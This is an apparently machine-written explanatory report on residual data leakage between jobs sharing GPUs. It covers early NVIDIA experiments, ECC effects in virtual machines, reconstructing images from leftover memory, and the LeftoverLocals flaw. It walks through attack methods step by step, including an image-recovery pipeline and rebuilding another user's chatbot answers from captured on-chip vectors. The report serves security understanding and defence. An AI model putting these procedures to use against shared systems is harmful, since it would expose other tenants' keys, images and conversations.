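# Residual data leakage between jobs on shared GPU accelerators

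## How a GPU stores data and how jobs come to share it

Residual data leakage on a GPU happens when one user's program reads data that another user's program left in the GPU's memory. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that runs many thousands of threads in parallel. Scientists use GPUs for simulations, and AI developers use them to train and run models. Because GPUs are expensive, universities, laboratories and cloud providers rarely buy one for each user. They install many of them in a cluster, a group of connected computers called nodes, and use scheduling software to assign them to users. One user's run on a cluster is called a job. When a job ends, the scheduler assigns its GPU to another user, and some of the data the job wrote may still be in the GPU's memory.

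Residual data is data that stays readable in memory after the program that wrote it has finished with it. It could be an encryption key, an image, the text of a chatbot's answer or some of a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) recovered such data from NVIDIA GPUs using only standard instructions, and believed they were the first to do so. In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a related flaw, LeftoverLocals, in GPUs from several other makers. The flaw matters wherever tenants (users or organisations with no reason to trust each other) share the hardware.

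### The levels of memory

A GPU consists of many compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and a large main memory that serves all of them. NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU has 132 of these units. Data moves through several kinds of storage, and the small, fast kinds are closest to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Registers are a GPU's fastest memory. Each one is only 32 bits wide, but every compute unit of an H100 has about 65,000 of them. They hold the values a thread is currently using, and the compiler decides what goes into them. Each compute unit also has on-chip local memory, a scratchpad that the program manages. A kernel that multiplies matrices, for example, copies a small tile of each matrix into the scratchpad to avoid repeatedly fetching the same numbers from main memory. The threads that share a scratchpad form a thread block and run together on one compute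 unit. Main memory is called global memory, and every compute unit can access it. Two levels of cache, L1 inside each compute unit and L2 across the whole chip, keep copies of recently used data from global memory.

The sizes below are for the H100 and come from NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture*. The last two columns are based on *Writing SIMT Kernels*, part of NVIDIA's manual for its CUDA programming platform.

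| Level | Size on an H100 | Who can use it | How long a program can rely on the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB per compute unit, about 33 MB in all | One thread | One kernel |
| On-chip local memory | Up to 228 KB per compute unit, about 30 MB in all | One thread block | One kernel |
| L1 cache | Shares 256 KB per compute unit with on-chip local memory | The hardware manages it | No guarantee |
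| L2 cache | 50 MB | The hardware manages it for all compute units | No guarantee |
| Global memory | Up to 80 GB | All threads | Until the program frees it or ends |

Newer GPUs mostly enlarge the outer levels of memory. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, the B200 has the same amount of register space and on-chip local memory per compute unit as the H100, but up to 180 GB of global memory. The Blackwell generation also adds Tensor Memory, a separate on-chip store for matrix arithmetic where data can also remain.

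The relative sizes of these memories affect what an intruder could find in each. All the registers and scratchpads of an H100 together have less than a thousandth of the capacity of its global memory. A complete set of model weights can stay in global memory for days. On-chip memory holds only the fragments in use at the moment, though many different fragments pass through it over the course of a run.

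Caches are slightly different because a program cannot address them directly. It requests an address in global memory, and the cache supplies the data if it has a copy. Caches therefore matter here mainly as a source of timing differences. However, on NVIDIA's chips, L1 cache and on-chip local memory share the same physical storage, and the split between them can change from kernel to kernel. In principle, cells that cached one kernel's data can become part of the next kernel's local memory.

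The names for GPU memory are easy to confuse. The scratchpad is called "local memory" in OpenCL, a programming standard that works across manufacturers, "shared memory" in CUDA, and "LDS" in AMD's documents. CUDA also uses the term "local memory", but for each thread's private overflow space, which is in global memory rather than on the chip's compute units. NVIDIA explains that "local" describes who may use this memory, not where it is. The compiler puts large arrays there, along with any variables that no longer fit into registers, a process called spilling. A value that the programmer expects to be held briefly in a register can therefore end up in global memory, with no sign of this in the source code.

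### Kernels, contexts and the driver

A program that uses a GPU runs mostly on the CPU. When it has heavy arithmetic to do, it launches a kernel, which is a function that many GPU threads execute in parallel. (This is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.) A program running an AI model launches kernels in long sequences, often one or more for each layer of the network.

Before a program can launch its first kernel, it needs a context. A context is the GPU's counterpart of a process. It contains the program's state on the GPU and has its own address space. The program then requests global memory, copies its input there from the CPU's memory, launches its kernels, copies the results back and releases the memory. The driver, the software that controls the GPU for the operating system, carries out these requests and decides which physical memory each program receives.

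Di Pietro and colleagues pointed out that once data has crossed to the GPU, the driver controls access to it instead of the operating system. They argued that reviewers had thoroughly examined operating systems' isolation mechanisms, whereas NVIDIA's driver was closed-source and its documentation dealt with speed. They could not find out from any official source whether the driver zeroed memory after a program released it, so they had to test the hardware as a black box.

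Separate address spaces protect a program's data in global memory only while the program owns that memory. While program A owns a region, program B has no address that leads to it. Once A releases the region and the driver gives it to B, B has a valid address for the same physical cells, and address translation does not stop it from reading any data A left there. The guaranteed lifetimes in the table have a similar limit. NVIDIA gives on-chip local memory the lifetime of one kernel, which means that programmers should not expect their data to be available afterwards, but does not guarantee that the data is erased.

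### Four conditions for a leak

For residual data to pass from one program to another, four things must all be true:

1. The data remains in memory after its owner has finished with it.
2. The same physical location goes to another program.
3. The new owner can read the location before writing to it.
4. Nothing clears the location in between.

Clearing memory means overwriting it, usually with zeros, before another program can read it. Without clearing, data remains after a program releases its memory because the driver only marks the region as free. The cells keep their values until something overwrites them or the power goes off.

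A program may keep a region of global memory for a whole job, but the GPU reassigns registers and on-chip local memory to new threads whenever a thread block finishes. If two users share the GPU, registers and local memory can pass from one user to the other many times a second. A defence that acts only at the end of a job is therefore too late to protect on-chip memory if another user's kernels ran during the job.

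Reading GPU memory before writing to it takes no special skill. A kernel can declare an array in on-chip local memory and copy out its contents without first writing to it. Language standards treat the result as undefined, but in practice a GPU that has not cleared the memory returns whatever is there. Trail of Bits notes in *LeftoverLocals* that GPU systems neither check for such reads while a program runs nor log them. In browsers, the WebGPU interface prevents these leaks by initialising the memory before a web page's code can use it.

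CPUs once had the same problem. The US National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide* traces the rule against it to penetration tests of about 1969 to 1973. Testers found that systems typically did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, so another user could request scratch space and read what earlier users had left. The remedy was to clear storage either when a program releases it or when the next program receives it. Modern operating systems follow this rule for main memory by giving each process new pages filled with zeros. The guide also warns that system designers commonly remember main memory but forget the registers of a co-processor. This warning applies to GPUs, which are co-processors with tens of megabytes of registers.

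NVIDIA's description of cudaMalloc, the function that allocates global memory, includes the sentence "The memory is not cleared," as reproduced in Docs.rs' *Function rcudnn::cudaMalloc*. This means a program can't assume that newly allocated memory is zeroed, but it doesn't establish that the memory can contain another user's data. The C language's ordinary allocation function for CPU memory comes with the same warning, and a program that uses it may find its own old data but not another process's, because the operating system zeroes pages when they move between processes. Whether another user's data can appear in GPU memory depends on what the driver and the hardware do when memory passes from one program to another, and only tests or a statement from the vendor can settle that.

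### Sharing in sequence and sharing at the same time

Two jobs can share a GPU in sequence, with the second starting after the first has ended. This is normal on any cluster, even one that gives each job whole nodes. The second user can find only data that survived the end of the first job. Jobs can also be co-resident, running on the same GPU or the same node during the same period. Co-residence gives an intruder many more chances to find leftover data, because on-chip memory passes to the intruder's job while the other job is still running. It also allows attacks that need no leftover data.

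There are several ways to put more than one program on a GPU at once:

- **Time-slicing** is the default on NVIDIA GPUs. Programs take turns on the compute units, each for a short slice of time. As NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a chapter in one of its manuals, explains, kernels from different contexts do not execute at the same moment.
- **Multi-Process Service (MPS)** is NVIDIA software that lets kernels from several processes run at the same moment, possibly on the same compute unit. Each process keeps its own address space.
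- **Virtual GPUs** are shares of one physical GPU that virtualisation software presents to virtual machines as separate devices. Depending on the configuration, the virtual machines take turns on the compute units or have some of their own.
- **Hardware partitions** divide the chip itself. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units and memory.

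Time-slicing combines the two kinds of sharing. All the programs keep their data in separate regions of global memory throughout, but they take turns using the compute units. A program may therefore get the registers and scratchpad that another program used a moment earlier, even if the two never run on the same compute unit at the same time.

Sources disagree about when a GPU switches from one program to another. Trail of Bits writes that GPUs generally finish one kernel before they start the next user's, because interrupting a kernel has a high overhead. NVIDIA describes time slices, as does *Behind Bars*, a study of isolation on NVIDIA GPUs by Gu, Levine and colleagues. The accounts may differ partly because Trail of Bits was describing GPUs from many makers. On-chip memory passes to another program either way, so residual data is a concern in both cases, but the timing affects where it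 has to be cleared. A GPU that can switch in the middle of a kernel cannot simply wipe the interrupted program's on-chip data, because it must save that data somewhere and restore it later.

MPS poses less risk between strangers than its description suggests, at least in its normal configuration. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, only one user on a system can have an active MPS server, and other users wait in a queue for it. Processes that run side by side therefore belong to the same user. An administrator can turn on a multi-user mode, but NVIDIA states that this removes the isolation between users.

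Comparisons of these methods often include a line for "memory protection". *GPU Concurrency* (Searles, 2021), a set of training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists both MPS and MIG as having it. This protection stops one program from accessing memory that another program currently owns, but it does not cover what happens to that memory after the program that owns it ends.

### The intruder, and what does not count as residual data

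The intruder in nearly all of this research is an ordinary user who has an account on the cluster or rents time from a cloud provider, and who can run any GPU code they choose. They have no administrator rights, no physical access to the machine and no altered driver. Such access is easy to get. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) lists the fact that even unprivileged users can run GPU programs among the reasons GPUs are hard to protect. The intruder can choose how much memory to request and when to launch kernels, but usually not whose job ran on the GPU before. A hostile administrator could do far more, and clearing memory between jobs would not stop them.

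An intruder of this kind can also use a side channel, which is a way to infer what another program is doing from timing or from competition for a resource, without reading its data. Gu and colleagues ran an attacker and a victim in separate MIG instances on one H100 and had the attacker time its own memory reads. One kind of read became slower whenever the victim launched a kernel. They could identify which language model the victim was running from the pattern of launches, and estimate how many tokens, or pieces of text, went in and came out, all without reading the victim's memory. Two cooperating programs can also use this effect as a covert channel, which is a side channel used on purpose to pass messages. The sender causes delays to signal a one and stays idle to signal a zero.

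The US government's catalogue of security controls also separates these problems. Its entry on information that earlier users leave in shared resources, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-4*, excludes covert channels. The entry uses the term "residual information protection", among other names, for controlling this leftover information.

An intruder can recover actual values from residual data, such as the numbers in a weight matrix, even after the victim has left, whereas a side channel gives only estimates, and only while the victim is running. Zeroing every byte of a GPU between jobs would stop residual data from leaking from one job to the next, but it would have no effect on the attack by Gu and colleagues.

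## The first experiments: data left in NVIDIA GPU memory, 2013 to 2016

Di Pietro and colleagues ran the earliest tests on two NVIDIA cards. The Tesla C2050, a scientific computing card from the Fermi generation, had 14 compute units and 5 GB of global memory. The GeForce GT 640, a consumer card from Kepler, the newest generation at the time, had two compute units and 2 GB. On each card they ran two unrelated processes under Linux, one as the victim and one as the intruder.

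### Three leaks on two cards

In the test of on-chip local memory, the victim launched a kernel 50 times, each time filling the scratchpads with known numbers. The intruder also launched a kernel 50 times, each time declaring an array as large as the scratchpad, writing nothing to it and copying out its contents. The intruder recovered everything the victim had written.

This happened because the CUDA software of the time gave the GPU to one context at a time and put launches from different programs in a single queue. Nothing wiped the scratchpads between launches from different programs, so the intruder received whatever the victim's latest kernel had left there. If the victim was partway through a calculation with many rounds, the leftover data were the intermediate values of the current round.

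The numbers also came out in their original order, which Di Pietro and colleagues had not expected. The order would have been lost if the GPU had distributed the two programs' thread blocks differently among its compute units. The researchers had each block record which unit it ran on and found that CUDA always assigned the first blocks in the same sequence, which on the Tesla began 0, 4, 8, 12, 2. An intruder could therefore reassemble an array spread over 14 scratchpads without guessing.

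However, the CUDA runtime zeroed on-chip local memory just before the victim's process exited. The intruder therefore had to run a kernel after the victim's kernel ended but before the victim's process exited. On a cluster that ran jobs strictly one after another, the next user would have found no leftover data in local memory, at least if the earlier process had exited normally.

The contents of global memory, by contrast, survived the victim's exit. The victim allocated four arrays of 64 KB each, filled them with known values and exited. The intruder then started, allocated four arrays of the same size and read them without writing to them first. The arrays contained exactly the values the victim had left, because nothing had cleared the memory when the victim's process ended or when the driver gave the memory to the intruder.

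When the intruder requested a different amount of memory, it recovered only part of the data, presumably because the driver then placed the intruder's arrays elsewhere. An intruder can get around this by requesting all the free memory. Mittal and colleagues describe a similar study by Bellekens and colleagues, in which the intruder requested at least as much memory as the victim and recovered some or all of the data. This leak matters most of the three for clusters because the two jobs don't have to overlap.

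The remaining leak used register spilling, the overflow of registers into global memory. The intruder's kernel declared more than 8,000 registers and copied out their contents without first writing to them. Many of these registers were in fact locations in global memory. On the GeForce, some of those locations belonged to the victim, which was still using them.

Di Pietro and colleagues had first zeroed the card's memory so that they could be sure where the data came from. The victim then wrote canary values, which were recognisable numbers that each included their own position in the array. A single run exposed little, but different runs reached different locations. With 32 KB of declared registers and a victim array of 32 MB, two runs yielded 64 KB. The total grew in proportion to the number of runs, from about 32,000 locations after 1,000 runs to 320,000 after 10,000. They thought an intruder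 could potentially read the whole array with enough runs, though they did not do so themselves. They also tried to alter the victim's data while the victim computed thousands of cryptographic hashes. All the hashes were correct, so the leak seemed to allow reading but not writing.

The spilling leak exposed memory the victim was still using, so the data was not strictly residual, and clearing memory on release would not have stopped the leak. Di Pietro and colleagues thought the cause was probably a bug in the driver's isolation code that let spilled registers land in memory another program had reserved. They could not reproduce the leak on the Tesla and did not know why. The two cards differed in both driver version and chip generation, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

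### Recovering an encryption key

Known test patterns are easy to find, so Di Pietro and colleagues tested the global memory leak on real software by attacking SSLShader, a publicly available program that encrypts web traffic on a GPU. They modified one of its test tools to repeatedly encrypt the same 4 KB of text (the opening of the *Divine Comedy*) using the standard AES cipher and a fixed 128-bit key.

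While this loop ran, the intruder requested all the global memory it could get and searched it word by word. An attempt succeeded if the intruder found either the complete plaintext or some words of the key. The intruder then zeroed the memory so that the next attempt could not find the same leftover data. Di Pietro and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 100 attempts on each card, rebooting the machine after each round. On average, 30% of attempts succeeded on the Kepler card and 12% on the Fermi card.

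These percentages are shares of attempts, not of data. They also depend on the search program having the actual text and key to compare with memory, which a real intruder would not have. Di Pietro and colleagues argued that an intruder could still narrow the search to a manageable number of candidates, because encryption keys look more random than most other data in memory, but they did not test this on the GPU.

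They also pointed out that an intruder normally sees only the final state of the previous program, and the final state of an encryption is the ciphertext, which is often public. The plaintext was still there because SSLShader kept it in a different part of global memory from the ciphertext. A program that overwrote its input with its output would have leaked less. SSLShader requested its memory through an unusual function that reserves memory on the CPU's side and makes it accessible to the GPU, but the runtime still copied the data into global memory when that was more convenient, and the copies leaked.

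The obvious remedy was to zero memory, and Di Pietro and colleagues measured how much time this would add. When a kernel overwrote its own on-chip local memory before finishing, it took an extra 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GeForce, however much of that memory it had used. For global memory, the added time rose in proportion to the amount cleared, and they called this overhead "not negligible". They wanted NVIDIA to clear memory in its own software, since few programmers who wanted speed would do it themselves.

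### Virtual machines and the accidental protection of ECC

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, and software called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines on one computer apart. In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (2014), Maurice, Neumann and colleagues tested whether data in global memory also leaked between virtual machines. They used passthrough, then the most common arrangement in GPU clouds, which gives one virtual machine a whole physical GPU until it shuts down and another takes over. One program wrote identifiable strings to global memory. The researchers then switched users, rebooted, reset the GPU or replaced the virtual machine, and a second program searched for the strings.

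The result depended largely on error-correcting code (ECC), a feature of data-centre cards that stores check bits so the hardware can detect and repair memory errors. The table gives the laboratory results for virtual machines.

| Event between writing and searching | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Another user on the same virtual machine | Leak | Leak |
| Restart of the virtual machine | Leak | No leak |
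| Reset of the GPU | Leak | No leak |
| New virtual machine | Leak | No leak |
| Power-off of the physical machine | No leak | No leak |

Maurice and colleagues found that with ECC off, data passed from one virtual machine to the next under both hypervisors they tried, Xen and KVM. With ECC on, the driver wiped the memory whenever it loaded. They concluded that this wipe was only a side effect of setting up error correction, because the same driver cleared nothing when it loaded with ECC off.

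ECC did not always prevent leaks. On a Tesla card in a non-virtual machine, the researchers varied persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded between programs to save start-up time. With ECC on, data leaked between users when persistence mode was on, but not when it was off and the driver reloaded for each program. An administrator who turned on persistence mode to make jobs start faster could therefore disable the protection without knowing it existed.

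Maurice and colleagues then rented GPU machines from Amazon. These had ECC on and persistence off by default, which was the safe combination. But a customer could turn ECC off to get back the 12.5% of memory that the check bits occupy, and data then survived a change of user, a restart and a GPU reset within the same rented machine. The researchers did not test whether data could also pass from one customer to another, because they could not be sure of getting the same physical GPU again after giving it up. Amazon's security team told them that it already addressed such concerns before handing machines to new customers. The experiments therefore showed a leak between virtual machines in a laboratory, but not between customers of a commercial cloud.

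Another experiment showed how hard it was for users to protect themselves. With administrator rights on a non-virtual machine, Maurice and colleagues could read the card's physical memory directly, one megabyte at a time, without going through CUDA. They ran an ordinary program, then a cleaning program that requested as much global memory as it could and overwrote it. They still found some of the first program's data, because the free memory had become fragmented and CUDA had not given the cleaning program every piece.

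### Turning leftover bytes back into pictures

Web browsers, which use GPUs to draw pages on screen, also leave data behind. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that widely used GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD did not initialise newly allocated memory. They used the leftover data to work out which web page a victim had visited, comparing its mix of pixel colours with profiles they had recorded beforehand of about 1,000 home pages. They could not identify pages outside that collection or reconstruct the page itself.

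Later researchers called this a side-channel attack because it identified the page from statistics. In this report's terms, it was a leak of residual data because the intruder read the victim's actual bytes, although Lee and colleagues had no way to decode them.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, which they first released in 2016, supplied one. An image in GPU memory is just a long row of numbers. Nothing marks where it starts or how wide it is, and without the width the rows cannot be stacked into a picture. Their program worked as follows:

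1. It filled all the GPU memory it could get with the byte value 255, which is white in an image, and released it.
2. It checked the amount of free memory repeatedly. A sudden rise meant that another program had probably just released some, and the intruder copied the contents at once.
3. It cut the copy into blocks of 4 KB, threw away those that were entirely white or entirely zero, and joined neighbouring blocks into longer pieces.
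4. It kept only pieces that looked like images. A pixel normally takes four bytes, three for colour and one for transparency, and the transparency byte is nearly always 0 or 255. If more than 20% of the bytes in the first or last position had one of these values, the program treated the piece as an image.
5. It worked out the width and put the rows in place.

The last step works because each row of a picture closely resembles the row above it. In an image *m* pixels wide, the number at position *x* is close to the number at position *x + m*, so the whole sequence nearly repeats every *m* steps. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into its regular cycles, shows this repetition as a series of evenly spaced peaks. If the image has *n* rows, the peaks are *n* apart, and the width is the total number of pixels divided by *n*. For example, a picture 1,024 pixels wide and 768 pixels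 high has 786,432 pixels. Its peaks are 768 apart, and 786,432 divided by 768 gives the width of 1,024.

Real pieces of memory also contain stray data before and after the image, which changes the spacing of the peaks. But the number of peaks still equals the width, so the program applied a second Fourier transform to the result of the first and read the width from the strongest peak. To find the left edge, it looked for the two neighbouring columns that differed most. Neighbouring columns inside a picture are similar, so a sharp break probably marks where the right edge of one row meets the left edge of the next.

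Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 29 photographs that their own test program had loaded into GPU memory. They recovered all 29, even when the pictures were as small as an icon. They still recovered 23 after adding so much random noise that a person could barely recognise the pictures.

They then tested four ordinary applications. They ran Google Chrome, Adobe Reader and the image editor GIMP on an AMD Radeon HD 6350, and Matlab, a program for scientific computing, on an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 750. Of these tests, only the Matlab one is evidence about NVIDIA, because the Chrome results, for which people often cite the study, and the other two tests concern AMD's driver.

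Chrome left the most revealing data. After a victim viewed a Gmail inbox and closed the browser, the intruder recovered 113 images. They included the browser tab with the victim's email address, part of the address bar, and pieces of the inbox with senders' names and the beginnings of messages. Software that searches for text and faces narrowed the 113 images to 31 worth viewing. From an online banking page, the intruder obtained the account balance, a credit card account number and transaction details. Chrome divides a page into tiles before drawing it, so the intruder recovered pages in pieces, with some tiles missing.

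Of the other programs, Adobe Reader left strips of text and parts of figures, some from pages that were not on the screen. GIMP left nearly complete pictures after some image filters and nothing after others, and it used the GPU only if the user had turned on acceleration. Matlab left a picture in large fragments, flipped along its diagonal because Matlab stores images column by column. Zhou and colleagues could restore some or all of the original by rearranging the fragments. On the NVIDIA card, filling the memory took about a third of a second and extracting the leftover data took about half a second.

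Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the method would work in a cloud, using their own virtual machines to avoid reading real customers' data. The machines had passthrough access to another AMD card, a Sapphire R7 250X. The intruder's machine filled the GPU memory and shut down, the victim's machine loaded the 29 photographs and shut down, and the intruder's machine started again. It recovered 25 photographs completely and two in part. Zhou and colleagues attributed the losses to the time it took to switch machines, during which other activity could overwrite the memory. The physical computer had to stay on throughout, since a restart would have reset the GPU. Together with the work of Maurice and colleagues, this shows that virtual machines did not by themselves stop one user from reading another's leftover data on either maker's cards. Neither team recovered another customer's data from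 a commercial cloud.

### What NVIDIA drivers do now

These results all come from cards and drivers of the early to mid-2010s, so they do not show what a current NVIDIA driver does when global memory passes from one process to another. There are signs that the driver now returns zeroed memory, but the public evidence is limited.

In a forum thread, *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?*, a user of Numba, a tool for running Python code on GPUs, reported that new GPU arrays came filled with zeros and asked whether programmers could rely on this. Someone replied that, as far as they remembered, memory from cuMemAlloc, the driver function that Numba calls, "is scrubbed for security reasons" so that information does not leak between users or processes.

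The user's zeros are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. A new array can also contain zeros because the driver cleared the memory when it set up ECC, or because the last program to use that memory left zeros there. A better test would repeat Maurice and colleagues' experiment on a current card, with ECC off and persistence on. A process under one account would fill global memory with canary values and exit, then a process under another account would request as much memory as possible and search it for those values. A clean result would apply only to that card and driver version.

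In *CUDA contexts*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one participant explained that contexts are generally isolated but had no details of how NVIDIA achieves this. The thread does not settle the matter either, since the cards that leaked data in 2013 already isolated contexts, at least for ordinary allocations.

NVIDIA warns in its description of cudaMalloc that the memory is not cleared, so programmers have no guarantee that it will be. Zeroing between processes is therefore best treated as behaviour users have observed rather than documented behaviour.

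Leaks of this kind continued after the 2010s. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes insufficient clearing of GPU global memory that could let a malicious process on the same GPU read leftover values. The entry lists the flaw's severity as 6.5 out of 10. Its description does not name a manufacturer, so it cannot count as evidence about NVIDIA.

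## LeftoverLocals: reading another user's data from on-chip memory

In 2013 Di Pietro and colleagues found that NVIDIA's scratchpads leaked data between programs. In the summer of 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who also worked for Trail of Bits, discovered the same kind of leak in GPUs from other manufacturers. He and his colleague Heidy Khlaaf disclosed it on 16 January 2024 under the name LeftoverLocals, after OpenCL's term "local memory". Its catalogue number is CVE-2023-4969, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) rates its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

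On the affected GPUs, nothing reliably clears the scratchpads between kernels from different programs. An intruder who launches the next kernel can copy whatever the earlier one left behind. According to Trail of Bits, the code can be shorter than ten lines, and the intruder needs only permission to run computing programs through a standard interface such as OpenCL, Vulkan or Apple's Metal. An ordinary account on the same machine is enough. ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* attributes to one expert the mistaken view that the attack requires physical access to the GPU.

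### The canary test

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested for the leak with two programs, a writer and a listener. The writer's kernel fills the on-chip local memory of every compute unit with a canary value, 123. The listener's kernel copies out the local memory without writing to it first, as the intruder's kernel did in the 2013 test. A program on the CPU then searches the copy for 123.

Both programs launch their kernels repeatedly, so the GPU keeps switching between them. On a server, the two can run under different user accounts or in different Docker containers, which isolate programs that share an operating system. On a phone, they are separate apps, and the tester switches between them. If the listener can reliably read the canary values, Trail of Bits counts the platform as vulnerable.

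The compiler can spoil this test by deleting the listener's reads, because the result of reading unwritten memory is undefined. It may also delete the writer's stores, because nothing in the writer's program uses them afterwards. The researchers marked both programs' scratchpad arrays to discourage these deletions, and had the writer fetch its canary value from memory instead of using a constant. They found a working version by trial and error.

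The canary value is needed because non-zero data in the scratchpad does not prove a leak between programs. On three devices with Arm-designed GPUs, the listener read non-zero data but never the canary value, 123. In a statement published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, Arm said it had examined the output and that the data came from memory the listener's own process had used earlier. The missing canary value fits Arm's explanation, although Trail of Bits could not itself establish where the data came from.

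### Which devices leaked

The researchers wrote four versions of the test: command-line programs for Vulkan and OpenCL, an app for Apple devices and an app for Android. Trail of Bits says it tested 11 devices from seven makers, but its tables list the 14 devices shown below.

| GPU maker | Devices tested | What the listener read |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G with built-in graphics | Canary values |
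| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (third generation), MacBook Air with M2 chip | Canary values |
| Qualcomm | Two phones, with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Snapdragon 835 chips | Canary values |
| Arm | One Samsung tablet and two Google Pixel phones | Non-zero data, but no canary values |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Zeros |
| Intel | One NUC mini-computer | Zeros |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Zeros |

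The leak occurred under several software stacks. It appeared on the RX 7900 XT through both Vulkan and OpenCL, on another AMD card under Windows, and on Apple devices through Metal.

All of these were consumer devices, so the survey did not test the GPUs that clusters usually contain. But AMD's security bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, gives fixes for several of its Instinct data-centre GPUs, including the MI250 and the MI300X. A cluster operator with these cards therefore has reason to take the flaw seriously, even though the public experiments used a gaming card.

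### What a clean result does not show

The one tested phone with an Imagination GPU returned only zeros, but two days before publication, Google told Trail of Bits that it had observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Imagination had released a fix the month before.

The same caution applies to NVIDIA and Intel. The NVIDIA test covered one GeForce card under Linux, with one version of each driver. NVIDIA said its developers had investigated the finding and determined that its products were not affected. That claim covers far more hardware than the test did, but NVIDIA did not publish its evidence. Trail of Bits suggested that earlier research on NVIDIA's leaks might have made the company aware of the problem. Intel never replied to the researchers. CERT/CC lists Intel as not affected, but the listing includes no statement from the company.

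A test can also miss a leak because of timing. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, wiped local memory on AMD GPUs after a compute kernel, but did so in a separate step, so a listener could run before the wipe. A listener that ran only after the wipe would have read zeros on a vulnerable machine. A compiler that deleted the listener's reads could also make a vulnerable machine appear safe.

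Even a sound result applies only to the memory the test reads. The zeros from the RTX 4070 are evidence about its on-chip local memory, but not about whether the card clears its registers or whether its driver clears global memory before giving it to another process.

In 2024, Trail of Bits knew of no portable test suite for simple GPU memory leaks, and reads of unwritten on-chip memory have remained hard to test in a standard way. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for tools that detect memory errors in GPU programs. It covers reads of uninitialised global memory, but its developers could not establish a reliable ground truth (the correct answer against which to mark a tool) for the same error in on-chip local memory. The benchmark concerns bugs inside programs more than leaks between users, but anyone designing a test for LeftoverLocals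 also has to decide what an uninitialised read should return.

### How much data one capture contains

The amount of data a listener can capture at once depends on the size of the GPU's on-chip local memory. The Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units, each with 64 KB of it. Since a kilobyte of memory is 1,024 bytes, the total is:

84 × 64 × 1,024 = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB

Trail of Bits combined this figure with the structure of a language model. The model in its demonstration has about 33 layers, which the GPU computes one after another. If the listener runs once after each layer, the captures add up:

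33 × 5.5 MB = about 181 MB

The calculation covers one pass through the model's layers, although Trail of Bits describes the result as the leak for each query. A language model makes a new pass for every token it generates, so a long answer gives the listener many more chances to capture data. Much of that data will be repetitive because each pass uses the same weights.

Both results are upper limits. They assume that the victim's kernel has filled every scratchpad and that the listener runs after every layer. They also count only the data left when a kernel ends, not data it overwrote earlier.

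### Recovering a chatbot's answers

Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that such fragments could be valuable by using them to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model. The victim ran llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, on the RX 7900 XT. The model was a compressed version of WizardLM-7B, which has about seven billion weights and is publicly available on Hugging Face. The intruder ran a listener as a separate process on the same GPU.

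#### Identifying the model

The intruder first needs to know which model the victim is running. Most of the work in each layer is multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs. When the kernel doing this multiplication ends, the last tiles it copied from both matrices are still in on-chip local memory.

Trail of Bits estimated that each capture would be about half weights and half inputs, roughly 2.5 MB of each, which comes to about 80 MB of weights over 33 layers. The matrices in many layers take up hundreds of megabytes each, so 80 MB is far too little to copy the model. But an intruder who finds the same weights in a public model can download the rest.

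The researchers assumed that this matching would be straightforward and did not report testing it. The assumption is reasonable, because two unrelated models are very unlikely to share even a few thousand consecutive weights. Searching a large collection of models would still take some work, especially if the victim's software had rearranged the weights or converted them to another number format.

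#### Capturing the input to the last layer

Once the intruder has the public model, the most useful thing to capture is the input to the output layer. This input is a vector, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed. The output layer turns it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, with high scores for likely continuations of the text.

In slides for a talk in 2024, Trail of Bits gave the dimensions for this model. The input vector *x* has 4,096 numbers, and the weight matrix *W* has 32,001 rows, one for each token, with 4,096 numbers in each row. The score of token *i* is

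score(*i*) = *W*(*i*,1) × *x*(1) + *W*(*i*,2) × *x*(2) + … + *W*(*i*,4096) × *x*(4096)

The matrix contains about 131 million numbers, far too many to fit in on-chip memory. The intruder doesn't need to steal them, because they are in the downloaded model. The vector changes with every token and exists only in the victim's session, but it is small. Each of the 32,001 scores requires the whole vector, so an efficient kernel keeps a full copy in local memory, where the listener can read it.

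Trail of Bits gives the vector's size as about 4 KB. This seems to count one byte per number, since 4,096 ordinary 32-bit numbers would occupy 16 KB. The attack works with either size, because both fit easily into a 64 KB scratchpad.

The listener also has to recognise the right capture among all the others. The researchers looked for a 4 KB run of floating-point numbers with zeros on either side, which in their tests came from the output layer nearly every time. They expected that an intruder would need a new pattern for a different model or GPU.

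#### Recomputing the text

The intruder then multiplies the captured vector by the public weight matrix, as the victim's GPU did, to get the next token of the answer. Repeating this for each token reproduces the answer as the model writes it. The method doesn't recover the user's questions, although the answers often make them obvious.

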